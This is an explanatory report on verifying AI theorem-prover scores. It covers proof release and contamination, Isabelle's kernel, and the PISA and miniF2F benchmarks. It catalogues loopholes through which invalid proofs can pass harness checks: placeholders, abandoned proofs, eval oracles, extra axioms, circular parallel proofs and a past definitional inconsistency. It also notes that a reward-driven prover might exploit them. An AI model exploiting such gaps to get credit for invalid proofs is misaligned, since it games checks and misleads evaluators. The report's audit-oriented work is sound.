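### Releasing proofs without training on them

Outsiders need a laboratory's proofs to recheck its results. But if the laboratory publishes them, later models may train on them and get credit for solving problems whose solutions they have memorized.

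Researchers have disagreed, sometimes within a single thread, about whether to post benchmark solutions and corrections publicly. When Xu mentioned that he had found a proof of the problem with nested fractions, Mert Ünsal of the Kimina team objected that if the problem came from the miniF2F test set, a public forum was a poor place for solutions because a large enough model could memorize them. Poiroux had kept his corrected ProofNet off GitHub for a similar reason. Wieser replied that the Lean community was unlikely to check theorem statements anywhere but GitHub, and Poiroux then accepted the idea of a GitHub version.

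Axiom Math ran its prover on the 2025 Putnam and, in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), announced the release of all 12 proofs in January 2026. Its repository lists the Lean version, 4.21.0, which a later recheck would need. The same 12 problems expanded PutnamBench from 660 problems to 672, so any prover trained since the release could have seen formal solutions to 1.8% of the benchmark, though Axiom's statements may differ from PutnamBench's.

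Formal proofs of *PutnamBench* problems now exist, and the benchmark's website prints one by GPT-4o. The same page still claims that direct contamination is impossible because nobody has written such proofs. English solutions to Putnam problems have also been public for decades. Keeping Lean proofs secret therefore protects only part of what a model needs, though turning an English argument into valid Lean is a large part of what these benchmarks measure.

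The usual compromise is for the maintainers to check the proofs privately. DeepSeek sent its 49 PutnamBench proofs to George Tsoukalas, who warned that verifying so many would take some time. Aleph's perfect run averaged 924 lines per proof, about 620,000 in total. A program can check that many lines, but nobody is likely to compare them all with the English problems by hand.

Private checks also go out of date. Lean had four releases with soundness fixes in 2026, and each was a reason for the maintainers to recheck the proofs. If the proofs were public, anyone with a spare computer could recheck them.

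lean-eval keeps an encrypted copy of each submission, so its maintainers can rerun old proofs without asking the solver. A laboratory that won't hand over its proofs can instead publish a cryptographic hash of each one on the day it announces a score. The hash reveals nothing useful for training, and if the laboratory later shows a proof to an auditor, the auditor can check it against the hash to confirm that it hasn't been replaced with a better one.

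Keeping proofs secret is most useful while scores are low and the benchmark still separates the best provers. Several systems now report perfect scores on PutnamBench, so leaked proofs would do less harm to the ranking at the top, and a single invalid proof would be enough to disprove a perfect score. Public solutions would make the benchmark less useful for testing smaller models, but there is now more reason to release the proofs behind the perfect scores than to withhold them.

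## Isabelle benchmarks

To recheck an Isabelle score, an auditor usually has to run the source again because Isabelle, unlike Lean, normally keeps no full proof that could be exported to another kernel. The conclusions an auditor can draw from a rerun depend on how Isabelle's kernel works and on what the harness let the prover write.

### A kernel built as a data type

Isabelle's kernel follows a design from the LCF provers of the 1970s and 1980s. Isabelle is written in ML, whose strict types stop code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. For example, a tactic that has "A implies B" and "A" as theorems can get "B" only by passing both to a kernel function.

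The protection depends as much on the programming language as on the kernel. In a 2015 mailing-list debate, Isabelle's main developer, Makarius Wenzel, argued that even a kernel with a full correctness proof is unreliable if users can tamper with the environment it runs in. He gave Isabelle three pluses out of three for its ML environment, but only one for keeping the critical code small, where HOL Light got three. So Isabelle's own core isn't tiny, though Paulson criticized Lean for putting too much in its kernel.

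Isabelle source files, called theories, can also contain ML code that runs during checking. Tjark Weber pointed out in the same debate that if somebody claims a theory proves Fermat's Last Theorem, no machine can decide whether that is true, because the embedded code can change how Isabelle behaves. Lawrence Paulson replied that people usually check a development by running a build and looking at the output, and that using a proof assistant doesn't remove the need to trust the proof's author. Trusting the author works among colleagues but not when an AI generated the proof.

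Isabelle can optionally record full proofs. According to Kunčar and Popescu's *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2019), Krauss and Schropp translated recorded proofs into set theory and rechecked them there. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) provides a proof checker for Isabelle's underlying logic. Either approach could give an auditor an independent check, but only after rerunning the source with recording switched on.

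### PISA and the Isabelle version of miniF2F

PISA is a benchmark built from existing human-written proofs. Its problems come from the main library of Isabelle/HOL (Isabelle with higher-order logic, the most common setup) and from the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), an online collection of Isabelle developments organized like a scientific journal. *HybridProver* (2025) puts the Archive at around 170,000 theorems, and *Thor* (2022) dates PISA's copy to October 22, 2021.

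PISA reserves 4% of its theorems for testing. *Thor* reported results on a random 3,000 of them, while *Baldur* (2023) used the whole test set, which had 6,336 theorems after entries that weren't proper theorems were removed. For a prover that solves about half the problems, the choice of sample alone could move the score by about 1.3 percentage points either way, or 39 problems out of 3,000. A few invalid proofs therefore matter much less here than on miniF2F, but an auditor still needs to know which 3,000 theorems the laboratory used.

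Every PISA theorem also has a human proof that Isabelle accepted, so false statements should be far rarer than on PutnamBench. But models may have been trained on those proofs. *Baldur* warns that its model's training data included code that may have contained some of them.

The Isabelle version of miniF2F covers the same competition problems as the Lean version. *Thor* did not distinguish between the validation and test halves because it hadn't used the validation half to choose a model. *ProofAug* (2025) used its own curated copy of the test set. As with Lean, two scores labeled "miniF2F, Isabelle" may therefore be based on different statements.

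Newer work hasn't replaced these benchmarks. *HybridProver* still used PISA's 2021 data in 2025, and PutnamBench's 640 Isabelle problems are the main harder alternative. *IsabeLLM* (2026), which used a language model for proofs about consensus protocols, is closer to an applied project than to a leaderboard.

"PISA" is also the name of the program that many laboratories use to run Isabelle. It takes commands one at a time and returns the resulting proof state, which suits a model that builds a proof step by step. *ProofAug* ran 12 copies of it in parallel. *HybridProver* instead sends files to Isabelle's own server, and *IsabeLLM* inserts the model's proof into a theory file and rebuilds it. *Isabelle Pool Server* (Ren and Li, 2026) describes a service that runs quick checks in a running session during training and uses a fresh batch build for the final verdict.

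### Placeholders and abandoned proofs

An interactive Isabelle session accepts the placeholder `sorry`, but a batch build with default settings treats it as an error. A harness that relies on an interactive session therefore has to check for `sorry` itself. During training, *HybridProver* gave a reward of 1 for a proof that passed, 0.2 for a well-formed proof that failed, and −0.2 for output containing `sorry`.

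Searching the text for `sorry` is crude, since the word can also appear in a comment. Ren and Li's service instead looks for `sorry` as a command after Isabelle has parsed the file. It also looks for `oops`, which abandons a proof without creating a theorem. A theory with an abandoned proof can build without errors, so a harness that checks only for errors may credit a theorem that doesn't exist. Something similar happened with DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs. Looking up the theorem by name solves the problem in Isabelle too.

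Isabelle has options that permit `sorry` in a batch build or skip proofs altogether, mainly to save developers time. A report that a proof passed a batch build is therefore informative only if the laboratory also says that those options were off.

The command `thm_oracles` gives a second check by listing the unproved sources a theorem depends on, including `sorry`, but it may have missed some in the past. An old example posted by Kubota put a `sorry` in the proof that a type belonged to a certain class, then used the class to obtain a false theorem. The example's dependency check didn't connect that theorem to the `sorry`, though Isabelle may handle this case differently now. A default batch build of the whole file would still stop at the `sorry`, so there is good reason to run both checks.

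### Oracles and extra axioms

An oracle is a program whose output Isabelle accepts as a theorem without a derivation in the kernel. The kernel marks the theorem, and `thm_oracles` reports the mark. A batch build accepts oracles other than `sorry`, because they are an official feature.

This affects AI scores through a proof method called `eval`, which runs a calculation as compiled code. Haftmann (2024) labels it an evaluation oracle in Isabelle's example file *Small examples for evaluation mechanisms*. *ProofAug* and *HybridProver* both try `eval`, among other standard methods, when the model's own step fails. Some of their accepted proofs could therefore depend on compiled code, as Lean proofs with `native_decide` do.

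If Isabelle's code generator turned out to have a bug, an auditor could start with the proofs whose oracle list isn't empty. Striking them all out would be wrong, because a laboratory that allowed `eval` from the start was following its own rules, and many of the calculations are probably simple enough for a slower method to confirm inside the kernel. A fair audit would try the slower method and publish the score both with and without `eval`.

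Isabelle has another evaluation method, normalization by evaluation, which compiles expressions into a functional program. Aehlig and Nipkow (2025), in *Normalization by Evaluation*, prove that a successful evaluation gives a result equivalent to the input. Their proof covers a mathematical model of the method, so a mistake in the actual code or in the ML compiler could still produce a wrong answer.

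Sledgehammer calls external automated provers, then converts what they find into an Isabelle proof, as *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) explains. The kernel checks the converted proof, so Sledgehammer normally isn't an oracle, and a bug in an external prover should lead to a failed proof rather than a false theorem.

Extra axioms are a bigger gap. Lean's axiom check lists them, but Isabelle's oracle list doesn't, because an axiom isn't an oracle. A batch build also accepts them. Ren and Li's service refuses any text that contains the command for adding axioms. It also refuses ML code and commands that access files. The service doesn't yet compare theorems with reference statements or require an empty oracle list, but both checks are on its roadmap.

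### Proofs that finish later

Isabelle saves time by checking proofs in parallel. It can leave a lemma's long proof for another processor and let later proofs use the lemma immediately. If the long proof fails or never finishes, the later proofs depend on an unproved lemma. *Making Isabelle Content Accessible in Knowledge Representation Formats* (2020) notes that a theory can look finished while some of its proofs are still pending. A harness that reads the result then could record a false pass.

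In December 2016, Peter Lammich reported to the developers' list, in *Circular reasoning via multithreading seems too easy*, that a few lines of ML code could promise one theorem, deliver a different one and use the promise to prove False. Isabelle's editor showed no error, even when another theory imported the result. A batch build rejected the file because it compared the promised theorem with the delivered one.

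Makarius (2016), replying in the same thread, wrote that he knew about the risk of circular promises when he designed the parallel engine in 2007 and 2008. He had added some protection but called the area unfinished. He also thought code like Lammich's would break in so many other ways that no practical tool would use it. That is reassuring about accidents, but less so about a prover rewarded for every accepted proof. Forbidding ML code in submissions blocks this particular route.

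The table assumes default build settings and shows what each check reveals on its own.

| Problem | Batch build | Oracle listing |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` | Error | Normally listed |
| Proof abandoned with `oops` | No error | Fails, because the theorem doesn't exist |
| `eval` or another oracle | No error | Listed |
| Added axiom | No error | Not listed |
| Parallel proof that fails | Error | Not a test for this |
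| Different statement proved | No error | Not listed |

Quick checks in a session can be accurate for ordinary failures. Ren and Li took 200 proofs from Isabelle's analysis library and produced 597 broken versions by substituting `sorry`, removing the last step or misspelling a lemma name. Their service detected every broken proof, and its verdict matched that of a batch build in all 890 checks, which included undamaged proofs and whole theories.

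With no misses in 597 attempts, the miss rate for this kind of damage is probably below about 0.5%. But the researchers chose simple faults that a batch build would catch. The test didn't include oracles, added axioms or anything designed to get an invalid proof past Isabelle, so it supports using the session for training but provides little evidence about hostile proofs.

### The inconsistency in Isabelle/HOL's definitions

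Every check in the table could miss a fault that Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found in 2014. The fault involved definitions, which are supposed to introduce new names without making anything new provable about existing ones.

Isabelle/HOL lets one symbol have different definitions for different types, so a plus sign can mean one thing for numbers and another for matrices. It also lets users create a new type from some of the values of an existing type. In such a system, a circular definition can lead to a contradiction, as when a truth value is defined as its own negation. Isabelle therefore traced which definitions depended on which and rejected circular ones.

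The trace went from symbol to symbol but didn't pass through types. Kunčar and Popescu used this gap to make the size of a type depend on a truth value, then defined the truth value to contradict that size. Isabelle accepted both definitions, and a proof of False followed. In September 2015, Ramana Kumar told the mailing list that he could prove False in Isabelle2015 without warnings, errors, added axioms or oracles.

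Isabelle had similar faults before this one. Kunčar and Popescu write that Steven Obua found definitions in Isabelle2005 almost entirely unchecked, and that Isabelle2007 added a check that didn't cover types. In 2014 they found a separate error in that check, which led to a contradiction without using types.

Isabelle's developers disagreed about whether the gap was a bug. Wenzel argued that the manual had always described type definitions as axiomatic, which made users responsible for avoiding nonsense. He said Isabelle's kernel handled only inferences, not definitions. Popescu replied that the logical kernel includes the rules for definitions, wherever those rules are in the code. In a message that Kubota quotes, Tobias Nipkow said the issue "concerns and endangers the very core of what we are doing".

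Popescu's definition is the useful one for an audit. A false theorem could pass a clean build with an empty oracle list, so the flaw had the consequences of a soundness bug, regardless of what was in the manual. Wenzel's point about documentation matters when assigning blame, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether a particular proof was valid.

The repair extended the dependency check to types. Kunčar and Popescu first published it as a patch for Isabelle2014, and a version of it became part of Isabelle2016. Researchers have since strengthened the theory behind it. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) gives the first machine-checked proof that this kind of logic is consistent and corrects a few details of the original argument. In *A Verified Cyclicity Checker*, Gengelbach and Åman Pohjola describe an algorithm for detecting circular definitions and prove that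 it works.

The whole Archive was exposed to the fault, but Nipkow reported that Kunčar's experiments had found no such circularity, intentional or accidental, in either the Archive or the Isabelle distribution. The patch's web page, also titled *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, reports a build of both collections with the patch and no noticeable loss of speed. It also provides the known proof of False as a test file, which the patched version rejects. This was effectively a re-audit of a very large library, and it included a bad proof to confirm that the repair works, a step auditors often forget.

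### What such a fault would mean for an AI score

This fault doesn't put PISA scores in doubt. PISA's data date from 2021, and *ProofAug* ran its tests on Isabelle2022, both well after the repair. If someone found a similar fault in a current release, every score that relied on that release would be in doubt.

As with redefined notation in Lean, a prover could construct the circularity itself only if it can submit whole theories rather than just proof steps. For those submissions, an auditor could start with the files that define types or overloaded symbols, then rerun everything on a repaired version of Isabelle.

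A contradiction in the library would be much more damaging. Automated tools search the library for facts that help prove a goal, and a contradiction can be used to prove any goal. Sledgehammer might find it and use it on hundreds of unrelated problems, and the resulting proofs would look ordinary, even if the model never wrote a suspicious line. Kunčar's search of the Archive is therefore valuable for benchmarks as well as for mathematics, because a clean library rules out the worst case.

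The 2014 patch worked on Isabelle2014, so people could recheck existing theories with the same release and libraries, changing only the faulty check. Lean's kernel bugs are awkward to audit when the release or libraries have to change too. After a future flaw, the most convincing way to recheck an AI score would be with a similar patch for the Isabelle release used to produce it.

### Why valid proofs fail on a rerun

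Time limits are the simplest reason a proof that originally passed might fail when rerun. *ProofAug* allowed 10 seconds for each proof step and 120 seconds for Sledgehammer. A step that originally took 9 seconds would fail on a computer 20% slower. Running many copies of Isabelle at once can also cause timeouts, and *HybridProver* reports that multiple server processes competed for resources.

Starting Isabelle can also take much longer under load. In Ren and Li's tests, loading the analysis library took 6 seconds on an idle machine, but a median of 156 seconds with 32 workers. Once the sessions were running, the median check slowed only from 0.41 to 0.52 seconds. An auditor should therefore start timing after Isabelle has loaded, or many valid proofs may time out before Isabelle has read them.

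Automated search can also make results vary between runs. If a laboratory recorded only that Sledgehammer solved a step, the auditor would have to repeat the search, and the external provers might not find the same proof within the time limit. The laboratory should save the Isabelle proof that Sledgehammer produced, which the auditor can rerun without repeating the search.

New Isabelle releases break proofs, as Lean upgrades do. In *Simplifier fails when dealing with mix of Pure and HOL terms*, Makarius (November 2025) traced one failure to a July 2020 change that made Isabelle's simplifier substitute variables more aggressively. The Isabelle2021 release notes marked the change as incompatible and suggested a line users could add to restore the old behavior in a single proof. Makarius quotes a message in which Paulson counted 115 places in the distribution and the Archive that use the central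 part of that fix.

The Archive stays usable because people fix entries that a new Isabelle release would break. Each release has a corresponding version of the Archive (Isabelle, 2026), but small updates may not need a new one. For example, Isabelle2025-1 and Isabelle2025-2 share a version (Wenzel, 2026).

An AI prover's proofs get no such maintenance because they aren't in the Archive. The human proof of a PISA theorem may have been repaired several times since 2021, while the model's proof of the same theorem still depends on the old simplifier. An auditor should run the model's proof with the original Isabelle release and the matching version of the Archive, which takes time and disk space. Ren and Li note that PISA's instructions give each server its own copy of Isabelle and its prebuilt libraries, about 35 GB with the Archive included, so 12 servers would need about 420 GB.

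The checking should take a manageable amount of time. Ren and Li's batch builds took a median of 13.6 seconds each, with four running at a time. At that rate, building a separate file for each of PISA's 6,336 test theorems would take about six hours, and the 244 miniF2F test problems would take about 14 minutes. Theories that depend on large parts of the Archive could take much longer.

### No known recheck of an Isabelle AI score

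There is no known public recheck of an Isabelle AI score after a disclosed checker flaw, though one may exist in a little-read mailing list or code repository. Ren and Li explain why a training harness needs reliable verdicts by citing DeepSeek's inflated benchmark, which used Lean rather than Isabelle.

The lack of a recheck is weak evidence that Isabelle scores are sound. Isabelle's design blocks many bad proofs, and its best-known logical fault predates the main AI benchmarks. But fewer people have examined these scores, and `eval` alone is reason to check the stored proofs.

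A convincing recheck would need the complete theory for each solved problem, including its imports and any steps the harness added. The auditor would confirm that each file contained no ML code or new axioms, then build it from scratch in isolation with the original Isabelle release and Archive version. The auditor would then report which oracles each theorem's proof used and whether the theorem's statement matched the benchmark's. Timeouts would count as "no verdict". If the flaw was in the kernel or the definition checks, the auditor would also have to repeat the builds with a repaired version and show that this version rejected a known exploit.
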